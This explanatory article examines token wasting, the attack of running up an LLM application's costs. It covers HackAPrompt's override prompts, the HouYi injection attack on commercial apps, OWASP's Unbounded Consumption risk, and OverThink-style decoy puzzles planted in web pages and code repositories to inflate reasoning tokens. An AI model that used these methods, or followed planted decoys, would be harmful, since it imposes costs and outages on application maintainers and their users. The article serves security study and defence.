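# Token wasting: the attacker goal named in the HackAPrompt paper

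## What is token wasting, and what did the HackAPrompt paper show about it?

Token wasting is an attack that raises the cost of running an application built on a large language model (LLM), a program that reads and generates text. The attacker makes the application process or generate far more text than its task needs, and the maintainer, the person or company that runs the application, pays for the excess. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) lists token wasting as one of six goals that an attacker might pursue against such an application. The paper reports on HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition in which more than 2,800 people tried to make language models disobey their instructions. The competition did not test token wasting, and the paper gives only a definition, an example, and a short argument that its results might also apply to this kind of attack.

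### How a request becomes a bill

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English a token averages about four characters, and 100 tokens make about 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

An LLM application usually inserts the user's input into a prompt template, a set of fixed instructions written by the developer, and sends the combined text to the model. One HackAPrompt template, for a translation bot, told the model that its only job was to translate English into Spanish, then asked it to translate the sentence that followed, which was the user's input. The model receives the instructions and the input as one run of text and has no reliable way to tell the developer's words from the user's.

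In prompt injection, an attacker exploits that weakness by supplying input that overrides the application's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the input. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants it in something the application will later retrieve, such as the source code of a web page that a search chatbot reads. All the HackAPrompt entries were direct. An indirect injection could also run up costs by making an innocent user set off the expensive request.

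Providers usually charge the maintainer by the token, at one price for input and a higher one for output. The user may pay a flat subscription, or nothing. For a single request:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + ((reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price)

The input includes the template as well as the user's text. Reasoning tokens are intermediate text that some newer models generate before the answer. OpenAI bills them as output even though the user does not see them as answer text. (Providers also discount input that they have cached from earlier requests, which the formula leaves out.)

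OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 and $40. Because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, an attacker who wants to run up a bill with little typing will try to make the model write long outputs.

### The definition and its neighbours

Token wasting attacks, in the words of Schulhoff and colleagues, "use up the tokens of an application, inducing costs on the application's maintainer". They cite Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, for the idea. It sits in a list of six intents, that is, things an attacker wants to achieve:

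- prompt leaking, or extracting the application's hidden instructions;
- training data reconstruction, or extracting information from the data that trained the model, such as a patient's medical details;
- malicious action generation, or making the model produce a harmful command, for example one that deletes a database table when it should search it;
- harmful information generation, or producing text that is dangerous or breaks the provider's terms;
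- token wasting;
- denial of service, or stopping other users from reaching the service.

The last two differ only in purpose. Schulhoff and colleagues write that the same techniques serve both, and that the attacker may want to run up the maintainer's costs or block other users' access. A very long response does some of both because it costs money and occupies the model while it runs. Security practitioners have their own terms for such attacks, including "denial of wallet" and "Unbounded Consumption", an entry in the risk list of OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security.

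The HackAPrompt paper also groups token wasting, denial of service and harmful information generation under the term "token theft", on the grounds that users are in effect stealing the tokens for "unintended uses". That phrase describes token theft as a whole and is too broad to define token wasting. It also covers attacks that gain the attacker something, such as getting a customer-service bot to write abusive text with the maintainer's tokens. "Theft" describes that case fairly well, but it is an awkward word for an attacker who uses up the tokens and keeps nothing.

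Token wasting is one of the paper's six attacker intents, which are separate from its better-known ontology of 29 prompt hacking techniques. Schulhoff and colleagues built the ontology from earlier literature and the competition's entries. It sorts attacks by how they work, such as telling the model to ignore its context, hiding words behind typos or encodings, or splitting a request into pieces. An attacker could use many of these techniques to waste tokens.

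### The Declaration of Independence, priced

The competition's standard injection tells the model to ignore its instructions and say a set phrase. The paper's example replaces that phrase with a request to recite the Declaration of Independence. The paper lists this example under denial of service, and an appendix uses it again for both denial of service and token wasting. Schulhoff and colleagues do not report running it.

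Suppose the injection works on the translation bot. A normal one-sentence request in English might produce 20 tokens of Spanish. The Declaration is 1,695 tokens by the count in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, so the output is about 85 times as long. The input hardly changes. The template and injection together take fewer than 50 tokens, which cost at most a twentieth of a cent at $10 per million tokens.

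The financial damage depends on the model behind the bot. The table uses the two prices above, along with OpenAI's list price of $10 per million output tokens for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and the 2023 price of GPT-3.5-turbo reported by Liu and colleagues. It counts only answer tokens and assumes the same token count for every model, which is not quite true.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | 20-token translation | 1,695-token recitation |
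|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | $2 | $0.00004 | $0.003 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $0.0002 | $0.017 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $0.0008 | $0.068 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $0.001 | $0.085 |

Eight and a half cents is many times a tenth of a cent, but it is still a trivial sum. At the highest price in the table, an attacker would need roughly 11,800 recitations to cost the maintainer $1,000. The example therefore becomes a threat only with repetition or with outputs much longer than the Declaration. GPT-6 Astra can generate up to 128,000 tokens in one response, which would cost $6.40 if the application allowed it and the attacker could get the model to keep going.

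A user can also waste the translation bot's tokens without injection, by pasting in the whole Declaration and asking for it in Spanish. This request follows the rules, and the maintainer pays for a long input as well as a long output. With an injection, the attacker types only a dozen words to get well over a thousand back.

### What the competition measured

HackAPrompt ran in May and June 2023 with $37,500 in prizes. Schulhoff and colleagues set ten challenges, each with a template modelled on a real application, and let competitors attack GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) or FlanT5-XXL, an open model they could use for free. In most challenges, competitors had to make the model output exactly "I have been PWNED"; in one, they had to extract a secret key from the template. The organisers chose these targets because they were harmless and a computer could check them. Competitors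 solved nine of the ten challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

The roughly 600,000 prompts fall into two datasets with very different success rates. Competitors succeeded with 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts they submitted for scoring, but with 7.7% of the 560,161 they tried in the competition's online playground. The gap is mostly due to selection, since people experimented in the playground, sometimes with automation, and submitted what worked. The second-place team alone reports using 22,000 prompts against FlanT5-XXL. Neither rate therefore measures the chance that an attack on a given application will succeed.

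For token wasting, the scoring matters more than the success rates because it rewarded shorter prompts. A successful prompt's score was the challenge's difficulty (1 to 10) times the difference between 10,000 and the prompt's length in tokens, doubled on ChatGPT. (The paper prints 100,000 in the formula, but its worked example and the scores that the second-place team reproduces both fit 10,000.) The winning team first beat the ninth challenge with more than 4,000 tokens, then cut the prompt to about 950, then 500, then 227, which by this rule raised its score from roughly 108,000 to 176,000. The output had to be short too, because even an extra full stop after the target phrase made the entry fail. Competitors spent weeks learning to use as few tokens as possible in both prompts and outputs.

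Token wasting in the playground would not have cost a maintainer money either, because people who used the OpenAI models there supplied their own OpenAI key and paid the bill. The second-place team capped responses at 30 tokens in its own testing tool to save money.

### Context Overflow

One competition technique, which Schulhoff and colleagues named Context Overflow, used thousands of tokens and could easily be mistaken for token wasting. Teams used it because ChatGPT would often produce the target phrase and then keep writing, which ruined the entry. A model's context window limits the combined length of a request's input and output, and the limit for this version of ChatGPT was 4,097 tokens. One team realised it could pad the input with thousands of tokens, leaving room for only about five tokens of output, just enough for the phrase. Learn Prompting's *Inside HackAPrompt 1.0* (2024),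 an account by the organisers, describes scores jumping as other teams worked out the trick.

Filling the window cost about 0.8 cents at the 2023 price, more than twice as much as reciting the Declaration would have. It still wasn't token wasting by the paper's definition, because the competitor wanted leaderboard points and spent the tokens to make the output shorter. A drawback of defining an attack by its purpose is that a maintainer who found such a request in the usage log would see an unusually large charge but could only guess at the motive.

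### Do the results carry over?

Schulhoff and colleagues claim to cover three of the six intents: prompt leaking directly, and harmful information generation and malicious action generation by proxy. They say that the competition did not directly study token wasting, denial of service or training data reconstruction, but they believe the results "might generalize". The appendix defending this belief covers token wasting and denial of service together in a few sentences. They argue that an attacker could replace the target phrase with the Declaration to get an exceedingly long response, which would tie up the service and could cause downtime. They do not extend the argument to the cost of generating the response.

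The argument that an attacker can run up an application's costs depends on three conditions. First, the attacker's text must override the application's instructions. The competition is strong evidence that it can, at least for three models of 2023. Second, the attacker must be able to substitute any instruction. That is plausible, though the competition's target, a fixed phrase of a few words, is about the least demanding thing to ask of a model. Third, the model must write at length and the application must let it. The competition provides almost no evidence of this because it scored long outputs as failures.

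Some of the evidence supports the HackAPrompt paper's view. Competitors complained that ChatGPT wrote too much, so long output was easier to get from that model than short output. Many of the prompts that failed in the playground may have taken control of the model but produced an unwanted paragraph. An attacker trying to waste tokens would count those as successes, so the playground's 7.7% success rate could be an underestimate for that attacker.

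However, a model may decline to recite a long document, summarise it, or stop early. Applications may also cap the length of a response. The competition's scoring system seems to have done this. According to the second-place team, it limited output to 1,024 tokens for every model except ChatGPT, where the organisers had left the limit out by mistake. The Declaration would have exceeded that limit. Prompts may also stop working when a model is updated. Schulhoff and colleagues found that prompts transferred inconsistently between models, and that those written for ChatGPT did poorly even on a slightly later version of it.

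A researcher could check part of this by measuring how long the outputs ran when an injection only partly worked, since the released playground data includes each model's response. The paper itself analyzes the length of the prompts.

### Liu et al. and the price of free use

The source for the definition comes closer to showing a real financial cost. Liu and colleagues built an automated attack called HouYi and tried it on 36 applications, most of them commercial products. HouYi treats each application as a black box. It first sends ordinary questions and uses a language model to infer the application's purpose from the answers. It then assembles an input from three parts: one that looks like normal use, one that gets the model to treat the original task as finished, and one that contains the attacker's request. A model grades the response, and HouYi revises the parts until the attack works.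 The second part is based on SQL injection, a database attack in which the input ends the programmer's command and starts a new one.

HouYi succeeded against 31 of the 36 applications. One of its five test requests asked for a sorting program in Python, a task unrelated to most of these products, and 29 of the 31 complied in all five attempts. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, a note-taking service with over 20 million users. Most of the applications that resisted the attack used specialised models or processed the model's output heavily before showing it.

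Liu and colleagues call this "prompt abuse": developers pay for the model, and attackers use it for free for whatever they like. They estimate the cost for one application, Parea, a free tool that rewrites users' prompts, at $259.20 a day, based on 90,000 tokens a minute for 1,440 minutes at $0.002 per thousand tokens. This is an extrapolation, since nobody ran Parea at that rate or looked at its invoices, and it assumes that an attacker keeps up the equivalent of 53 Declarations a minute around the clock. They also mention losses in the millions of dollars. Applying the Parea figure to all 31 applications for a year gives about $2.9 million, so the claim follows if every application is attacked at that rate all year. Prices have changed since, and the same volume of output from GPT-6 Astra would cost $6,480 a day.

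HouYi's results are weak evidence about long outputs. Liu and colleagues advise keeping responses to about 20 words and getting anything longer in parts. Two applications with limits on length and format wrote the sorting program every time but fulfilled requests for longer text only once in five attempts. Liu and colleagues suspect that the lengthy responses caused internal errors. They counted an error as a failed attack, which is correct for an attacker who wants to use the model. But an error may still serve an attacker who only wants to cost the maintainer money, because an application can time out or reject a response after the model has generated it, and the provider may charge for those tokens even if nobody reads them.

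Free use and pure waste need separate evidence, although both add to the company's bill. A free user gains something and has a reason to keep coming back. Free use already happens. In 2026, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that developers had found that the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service bot would write code, and that one of them had connected it to an open-source programming tool. Chipotle soon fixed the problem. A law professor interviewed by Gizmodo thought it had not meaningfully affected the company's costs.

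A free user wants useful answers and prefers to go unnoticed by the maintainer, and both limit the maintainer's bill. An attacker who wants to waste tokens doesn't need the answers and wants the bill to be large. Neither HackAPrompt nor HouYi was designed to measure how large such an attacker could make it.

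## How does token wasting relate to denial of service and OWASP's Unbounded Consumption?

Token wasting and denial of service both make an application do too much work. The harm depends largely on how the maintainer pays for computing. A maintainer who runs a model on its own machines has fixed capacity, so a flood of long requests makes other users wait while the monthly cost hardly changes. If the maintainer instead buys model use by the token from a large cloud provider, it may never run short of capacity. In that case the service stays up but the bill grows, which security practitioners call denial of wallet.

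Token wasting can cause a denial of service as well as a financial loss. Suppose a maintainer using GPT-6 Astra sets a monthly budget of $1,000 and switches the application off when the money runs out. An attacker who gets the model to write 20 million tokens uses up the budget and shuts everyone else out.

Denial of wallet is also a little broader than token wasting, because many applications now let the model call paid services such as a search engine, and an attacker can run up those charges too. OWASP's description of the risk has also broadened over three editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks that practitioners compile.

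### 2023: Model Denial of Service

The first edition of OWASP's list placed the risk fourth, under the title Model Denial of Service. OWASP's *LLM04* describes an attacker who uses an exceptional amount of a model's resources, which worsens the service for everyone and may also bring high costs. OWASP (2023) includes "service degradation or high costs" in its short summary of the list. The entry therefore covered cost from the start, although its title did not mention it.

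Four of the entry's six examples involve inputs that fill or overflow the context window. The window limits how much each of these requests can cost someone paying by the token, because a model cannot read more text than fits in it. On the version of ChatGPT that HackAPrompt competitors attacked, a full window cost less than a cent. The other two examples are queries that use unusual spelling or character sequences and queries that make an agent, a model that works through a task in steps, keep adding jobs to its own queue. The HackAPrompt paper illustrates token wasting with a short request for a very long answer, which is not among the entry's examples.

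OWASP's attack scenarios are closer to token wasting. In one, an attacker repeatedly sends difficult requests, which slows the service and raises the host's bills. Another is an indirect prompt injection that wastes resources. A tool built on a language model reads a web page while gathering information for a harmless question, and text on the page makes it request many more pages.

### 2025: money gets a name, and model theft moves in

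In the 2025 edition, OWASP replaced its 2023 entry on denial of service with Unbounded Consumption, in tenth place. OWASP said in its announcement that the new entry expanded on denial of service to include resource management and unexpected costs. That somewhat overstates the change, because the 2023 entry already mentioned higher bills, but the new entry did give the financial attack its own name and example.

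OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes the problem as an application that lets users "conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of a trained model to produce an output. Only two of the entry's seven examples closely resemble token wasting.

| OWASP's 2025 example | What the attacker does | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length input flood | Sends many inputs of different lengths to exploit inefficient processing | Denial of service |
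| Denial of wallet | Sets off a large volume of operations that the victim pays for by use | Token wasting |
| Continuous input overflow | Keeps sending inputs longer than the context window | Denial of service |
| Resource-intensive queries | Sends unusually demanding requests | Token wasting in method, denial of service in the harm described |
| Model extraction | Collects enough outputs to copy part of the model | Neither |
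| Functional model replication | Uses the model's outputs to train a rival model | Neither |
| Side-channel attacks | Exploits input filtering to learn the model's weights and design | Neither |

Token wasting and denial of wallet are closely similar but not identical. OWASP describes denial of wallet as involving a high volume of operations, so an attacker could send thousands of ordinary requests, none longer than it should be. OWASP also says that the burden falls on "the provider", which must mean whoever provides the application, because the company that sells the model by the token would collect the money.

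Resource-intensive queries work like token wasting, since one request triggers far more computation than usual. OWASP lists long processing times and system failure as their harms. The entry cites *Sponge Examples*, which studies inputs that raise a neural network's energy use and response time. The same input could produce a large bill or slow the service.

The last three examples are about stealing a model. Someone who copies a model's behaviour wants its answers, and may send an enormous number of requests to get them. The maintainer pays for those requests, but the expense is a by-product. OWASP had a separate entry for this in 2023, called Model Theft. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a company that sells AI testing tools, describes how OWASP merged that entry into Unbounded Consumption.

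OWASP justifies the merger by saying that attacks on service, money and intellectual property all depend on a common class of vulnerability. The argument is good for model extraction and replication, because both need many outputs and restricting use makes them slower and more expensive. It is less convincing for side channels. An attacker who learns something about a model's weights from how an input filter behaves might need few requests, so limiting consumption would do little to prevent the attack.

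### 2026: cost asymmetry

OWASP (2026) moved Unbounded Consumption from tenth place to sixth in the third edition of its list, published on August 3, 2026. Its identifier is now LLM06:2026. The year matters because LLM06 in the 2025 list was Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model more power to act than it needs.

According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by the web security company Invicti that quotes the new text, the largest change is a shift of emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry. OWASP warns that attackers can use crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows to set off "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". HackAPrompt's recitation example fits this description well.

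The gap between what an attacker spends and what the victim loses is a better test of an attack than total volume. Only a rich and determined enemy would bother spending a dollar to cost the victim a dollar. But if the chatbot is free to use, even a small charge to the victim per request is worth worrying about, because the attacker's budget no longer limits the number of requests.

Invicti names three things in the new edition that multiply the cost of one input: reasoning models, multimodal requests (which add images, audio or video) and tool chains (which connect a model to outside services). Eilon Cohen, a researcher at the security firm Pillar Security, described the effect of tool chains to ReversingLabs, a software security company. He said one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated calls to the model, queries to outside services, code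 execution, new cloud workloads and repeated retries of failed steps.

OWASP's 2026 entry on Unbounded Consumption describes token wasting better than earlier editions did, but it still covers model theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists model cloning among the consequences, along with disrupted service and unsustainable costs. A maintainer who reports an "Unbounded Consumption" problem could therefore mean model theft rather than token wasting.

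The OWASP list that includes Unbounded Consumption covers the model as a component inside an application. A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers a model that acts through tools and carries memory between sessions. According to Invicti, the Unbounded Consumption entry explicitly cross-references the agentic list. That makes sense for token wasting, which can happen in a component such as the translation bot or in an agent that is allowed to retry a task all night.

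### What the jump to sixth place means

OWASP ranked earlier editions of its list by a vote of practitioners. For 2026 the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort them into categories. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Project leaders told ReversingLabs that they kept the vote dominant so that one noisy year of data could not override it, although a quarter is enough to shift an entry when votes and incidents differ widely.

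The published explanations for the new rank give no evidence that attackers are running up more bills. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by another security company, attributes the rise to practitioners' votes, as the cost became visible on companies' invoices. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributes it to the resources and costs needed to tackle the problem. Neither account, nor Invicti's longer one, gives the number of incidents that OWASP classified as Unbounded Consumption.

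Even that number would be hard to interpret. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone, but OWASP kept it first, partly because it thinks heavy spending on defences keeps successful attacks out of the databases. Token wasting may go unrecorded for a different reason. A company that overpays for a month of model use may not know it was attacked, and if it does know, it has little reason to file a public record. The incident count for Unbounded Consumption would also combine token wasting with outages and model theft.

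(One news site lists the ranking differently. The table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* has Unbounded Consumption in tenth place, but the same article says that it rose four positions, which from tenth leads to sixth. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, also has it sixth.)

### A goal and a weakness

HackAPrompt describes token wasting as an attacker's goal of imposing costs on the maintainer, whereas OWASP's Unbounded Consumption is a weakness in an application that allows too much use. The two often occur together, because someone who wants to run up a bill will look for an application without limits, but either can occur alone.

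Unbounded Consumption can happen without an attacker. An agent might get stuck trying to fix a program, failing the test and trying again, each time sending the model its instructions and a history of its earlier attempts. If it sends 20,000 tokens at each step and takes 500 steps overnight, the input alone is 10 million tokens, which costs $100 at GPT-6 Astra's list price before any discount for cached text. This fits OWASP's description because the application allowed uncontrolled use, but nobody had the goal that HackAPrompt describes. Cohen likewise says in the interview with ReversingLabs that an attacker and a looping agent can both exhaust a budget and degrade the service for everyone else.

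A thief can run up a maintainer's bill without prompt injection. Applications identify themselves to a model provider with a secret key, and anyone who obtains it can send requests that the provider charges to the maintainer. These requests bypass the application's template, so the thief has no developer instructions to override. The 2026 OWASP entry explicitly includes stolen credentials. HackAPrompt's list covers the goals of people who manipulate prompts, so this theft falls outside it even if the bill is the same. The thief probably wants free use of the model, with the maintainer's loss as a side effect.

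Since 2023, OWASP has cited a real incident of this type at Sourcegraph, a company that makes programming tools. According to OWASP, an attacker used a leaked administrator credential to change the limits on how many requests users could send, which could have disrupted the service by allowing abnormal numbers of requests. OWASP gives no figure for the cost. There is also no reliable cost figure for the Chipotle case, the clearest recent example of people using a public chatbot as a free assistant.

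Suppose the translation bot's maintainer limits each account to 20 requests an hour and each answer to 2,000 tokens. An attacker can still inject the request for the Declaration of Independence, which fits under the cap. If the attacker uses one account's full allowance day and night, the output costs about $41 a day at GPT-6 Astra's price. This is token wasting, even though every request stays within the limits. OWASP's first entry, Prompt Injection, describes the flaw better than its sixth entry does.

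OWASP gives no number at which use becomes "excessive". This bot's limits permit $41 of useless text a day and may be too loose, in which case the application has the weakness after all. But if any successful waste proved that the limits were inadequate, every application that accepts requests from strangers would have the weakness. A legal translator might send 20 long documents in an hour and be a very good customer. The translator and the attacker differ in what they want, which can't be determined from the token count.

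The weakness is usually the more useful idea for a maintainer, who can find a missing limit before anyone exploits it. Adding the limit also helps against looping agents and careless users. The goal matters more to someone studying attackers, since it helps predict when they will stop.

### How other classifications divide the territory

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, already covers the asymmetry that OWASP stresses under the name "asymmetric resource consumption". CIRCL's *CWE-405 Asymmetric Resource Consumption (Amplification)* defines this as a product's failure to control situations in which an adversary can make the product consume or produce excessive resources without doing equivalent work or proving authorisation. The definition fits the translation bot, where a short injection produces a long answer. It fits the looping agent poorly because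 it requires an adversary. It also excludes some floods that OWASP would include, such as those in which the sender works as hard as the receiver.

Taxonomies of prompt attacks disagree more sharply about what "denial of service" means. Rao and colleagues (2023) use the term for prompts that stop a model from producing any output. On a pay-per-token service, that is nearly the reverse of token wasting, since the maintainer pays only for the input when the model writes nothing. HackAPrompt's example of denial of service is a model that writes far too much. Success rates for "denial of service" in the two papers could therefore measure opposite outcomes.

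The 2026 revision of the security company HiddenLayer's taxonomy is closer to HackAPrompt, as it lists denial of wallet as an attacker's objective. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses the term "cost harvesting" for running up a victim's costs. Like "token theft", that term misleadingly suggests that the attacker collects something.

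## How do attacks on reasoning models waste tokens?

When an attacker gets the translation bot to recite the Declaration of Independence, anyone who reads the answer can see the waste. With a reasoning model, an attacker can waste tokens less obviously by making the reasoning much longer while the answer stays short and correct.

The length of a model's reasoning depends on the input, so an attacker who controls part of the input can influence how many tokens the model uses. The maintainer pays for these tokens and can see from the token count that a request was expensive, but may be unable to find out why, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users the full reasoning. People on a free or flat-rate plan also have no bill to check.

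### OverThink: a puzzle hidden in a web page

*OVERTHINK*, which Kumar, Roh and colleagues posted in February 2025 and revised in 2026 with newer models, presents an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker is a third party who edits something that an application will retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. The edit adds a decoy puzzle, unrelated to anything the user wants, and gives the model a reason to solve it. When a user asks an ordinary question, the application retrieves the edited content, and the model works through the puzzle before answering. The application's maintainer pays for the tokens spent on both the puzzle and the answer. This is an indirect prompt injection, and the attacker needs no access to the model's internals.

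Kumar and colleagues write R(q, z) for the number of reasoning tokens that a model generates for question q with retrieved text z. The attacker looks for an altered text z* that does the following:

maximise the expected value of R(q, z*), while the answer stays close to the one the model gives with z

The formula uses an expected value because the same request can produce different amounts of reasoning each time. The condition on the answer keeps users from noticing the attack. Kumar and colleagues checked this condition by measuring accuracy and "contextual correctness". The second measure scores 1 for an answer that deals only with the user's question, 0.5 for one that mixes in the decoy, and 0 for one that deals only with the decoy. Some early versions of the attack failed because the model treated the puzzle as suspicious and ignored it, or skipped the calculation and assumed a result.

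An easier problem can use more reasoning tokens than a harder one. Averaged over three models, a Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. The proposed explanation is that a Sudoku has many small steps that the model can check. When it finds a mistake, it goes back and tries again, and every attempt adds tokens. A model that cannot tell whether a step in an olympiad proof is right would be less likely to go back. This hypothesis fits the low token counts for some other difficult material, such as quantum problems at 1,464 tokens.

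For most of their tests, Kumar and colleagues used Markov decision processes as decoys. These problems involve calculating the value of moving between states that carry rewards, and they averaged 14,932 tokens. An automated search can find decoys that trigger more reasoning by having a language model write variations and keeping those that produce the most.

### What the decoys cost

The largest test covered nine models, with the same general-purpose decoy inserted into every text. FreshQA pairs factual questions with long Wikipedia articles, SQuAD uses short Wikipedia passages, and the murder mysteries come from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The table shows average reasoning tokens per question for five of the models. The figure in brackets is the amplification factor, which is the number of tokens used under attack divided by the number used without it.

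| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 380 → 710 (2×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (5×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 670 → 1,810 (3×) |

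At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, the attack would raise the cost of o1's reasoning on a SQuAD question from $0.008 to $0.372. The extra reasoning is more than four times as long as the Declaration of Independence, but the visible answer grew only from about 30 tokens to 40, and every answer was still correct.

The factor of 46 is so high mainly because SQuAD questions normally need so little reasoning. On every dataset, the decoy made o1 use between about 6,400 and 7,300 more reasoning tokens. The factor also leaves out the cost of the input, which matters when the application retrieves long documents. With input included at $10 per million tokens, the cost of an o1 question on FreshQA would rise only about fourfold, from about 10 cents to 44 cents, even though the reasoning grew 13-fold.

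Accuracy did not always hold up as well as it did on SQuAD. On the murder mysteries, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66%, and GPT-5's fell from 80% to 74%. A single user would probably not notice the drop, but a maintainer who tests the application regularly might.

An attacker can make a decoy waste more tokens by tailoring it to a particular page, so that the user's question seems to depend on the puzzle. In a separate comparison on 50 FreshQA questions, an optimised decoy of this kind raised GPT-5's reasoning to 15,500 tokens per question with no loss of accuracy, although some of the decoy appeared in the answers. Kumar and colleagues report this as 27.7 times the normal amount, based on the 560 tokens given in their text. Their results table gives a baseline of 640, which would make it 24 times. At $50 per million tokens, the reasoning for each question would cost about 78 cents.

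At that price, the general-purpose decoy adds about 36 cents to an o1 question on SQuAD, so roughly 2,750 questions would cost the maintainer $1,000. The Declaration attack needs 11,800 recitations to cost as much, and the attacker has to send them all. With OverThink, other people send the requests, but the bill then depends on how often those people happen to retrieve the page.

### Coding agents

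Coding agents read a lot of material written by strangers. Kumar and colleagues placed decoys in README files, source code and skill files (instructions for particular kinds of task). They tested Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and OpenCode with Kimi K2.6. All three agents still produced programs that passed every unit test.

The abstract gives a maximum increase of 17 times, but the highest factor in the table of agent results is 12.7. The ranges below come from that table and cover all three possible decoy locations.

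| Agent | Reasoning tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 186 → 729–795 (3.9–4.3×) | 2,657 → 7,471–9,929 (2.8–3.7×) |
| Claude Code | 225 → 253–622 (1.1–2.8×) | 2,495 → 5,314–10,545 (2.1–4.2×) |
| OpenCode | 722 → 7,269–9,175 (10.1–12.7×) | 182 → 389–1,398 (2.1–7.7×) |

Kumar and colleagues conclude from the reasoning counts that Claude Code is more robust on average. The output counts make this doubtful. Agents sometimes wrote an extra program to solve the puzzle, which moved the work out of the reasoning and into the output. The maintainer pays the same price for both. A decoy in a skill file added roughly 8,000 tokens to each agent's total, although Claude Code's reasoning less than tripled. (The extra program is at least easier to spot than hidden reasoning, if the developer looks at the files.)

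Images work less well. Pictures with irrelevant artwork, charts or foreign-language text raised reasoning by 1.5 to 2.7 times on the three models tested.

### Are newer models more vulnerable?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, that few researchers have compared attacks across generations of models. The revised OverThink paper begins to make this comparison. On FreshQA with the general-purpose decoy, Claude 3.7 (February 2025) generated 1,710 reasoning tokens per question, while Fable 5 (June 2026) generated 3,900, or 2.3 times as many.

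Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. However, they compare total reasoning under attack, so a model that reasons longer about everything would look more vulnerable even if the decoy affected it no more than it affected older models. The results for OpenAI's models are also mixed. GPT-5 used 1.65 times as many tokens as the older o3-mini on FreshQA (the paper's text says 1.3 times), but it used fewer on SQuAD, 2,940 compared with 4,900.

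The paper adds that Fable 5 costs more than 16 times as much per token as Claude 3.7, based on prices of $50 and $3 per million tokens. This almost certainly compares an output price with an input price. Anthropic charged $10 for input and $50 for output on Fable 5.1. Sonnet 4.6, a later model in Claude 3.7's line, costs $3 for input and $15 for output, according to the price guide *Anthropic Claude API Pricing*. If Claude 3.7's output also cost $15, the output price rose by a factor of 3.3, and the reasoning for one attacked question would have gone from 2.6 cents to 19.5 cents, or 7.6 times as much. The $3 figure would make it 38 times as much.

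### When the user is the attacker

An attacker with an account can send expensive requests without involving anyone else. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and wants to cost the provider as much as possible. Only the attacker reads the answer, so it does not have to be correct.

Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. They rewarded each puzzle according to the length of the response, as predicted by a small network from an open model's internal state just after it had read the puzzle. The prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Measuring the actual length means waiting for the full response, which takes longer as the puzzles improve. In one test, the wait grew from 23 seconds to 191.

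The most effective version produced an average of 18,759 tokens per response across ten models, which would cost 94 cents at $50 per million. The paper says its attacks produced responses six to seven times as long as those to ordinary questions, using the average of two question sets. But problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, produced 11,926 tokens without any attack. A subscriber could cause nearly two-thirds as much waste by pasting in published competition problems.

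The paper's figure of 286.7 is the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt, which averaged 60 tokens in that version. The same ratio for the AIME problems is 97. The 286.7 figure cannot be compared with OverThink's 46, which is the length of the reasoning under attack divided by its length on the same question without the attack.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, also assume that the user is the attacker, but they use problems that make no sense. They split mathematics problems into premises and a final question, then apply a genetic algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly swaps parts between problems and removes premises, keeping the versions that produce long responses with many signs of hesitation. The resulting problems have no correct answer to preserve, and the tests measure only response length.

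On MATH, a set of competition problems, the attack raised DeepSeek-R1's average response from 355 tokens to 8,817, a factor of about 25. The abstract's figure of 26.1 compares the longest single responses. On the same problems, responses from OpenAI's o3 grew by a factor of only 3.9. The baselines also vary between tests. On unaltered problems from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic questions, DeepSeek-R1 averages 202 tokens in the main results but 685 in a later test of whether attacks transfer between models. For the same attacked response length, the lower baseline would give a factor more than three times as large.

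A Sudoku, whose steps the model can check, and a word problem with no solution both make the model use many tokens, perhaps because both lead it to keep trying. This is little more than a guess, since Zhang and colleagues say that research into the mechanism of overthinking is still limited.

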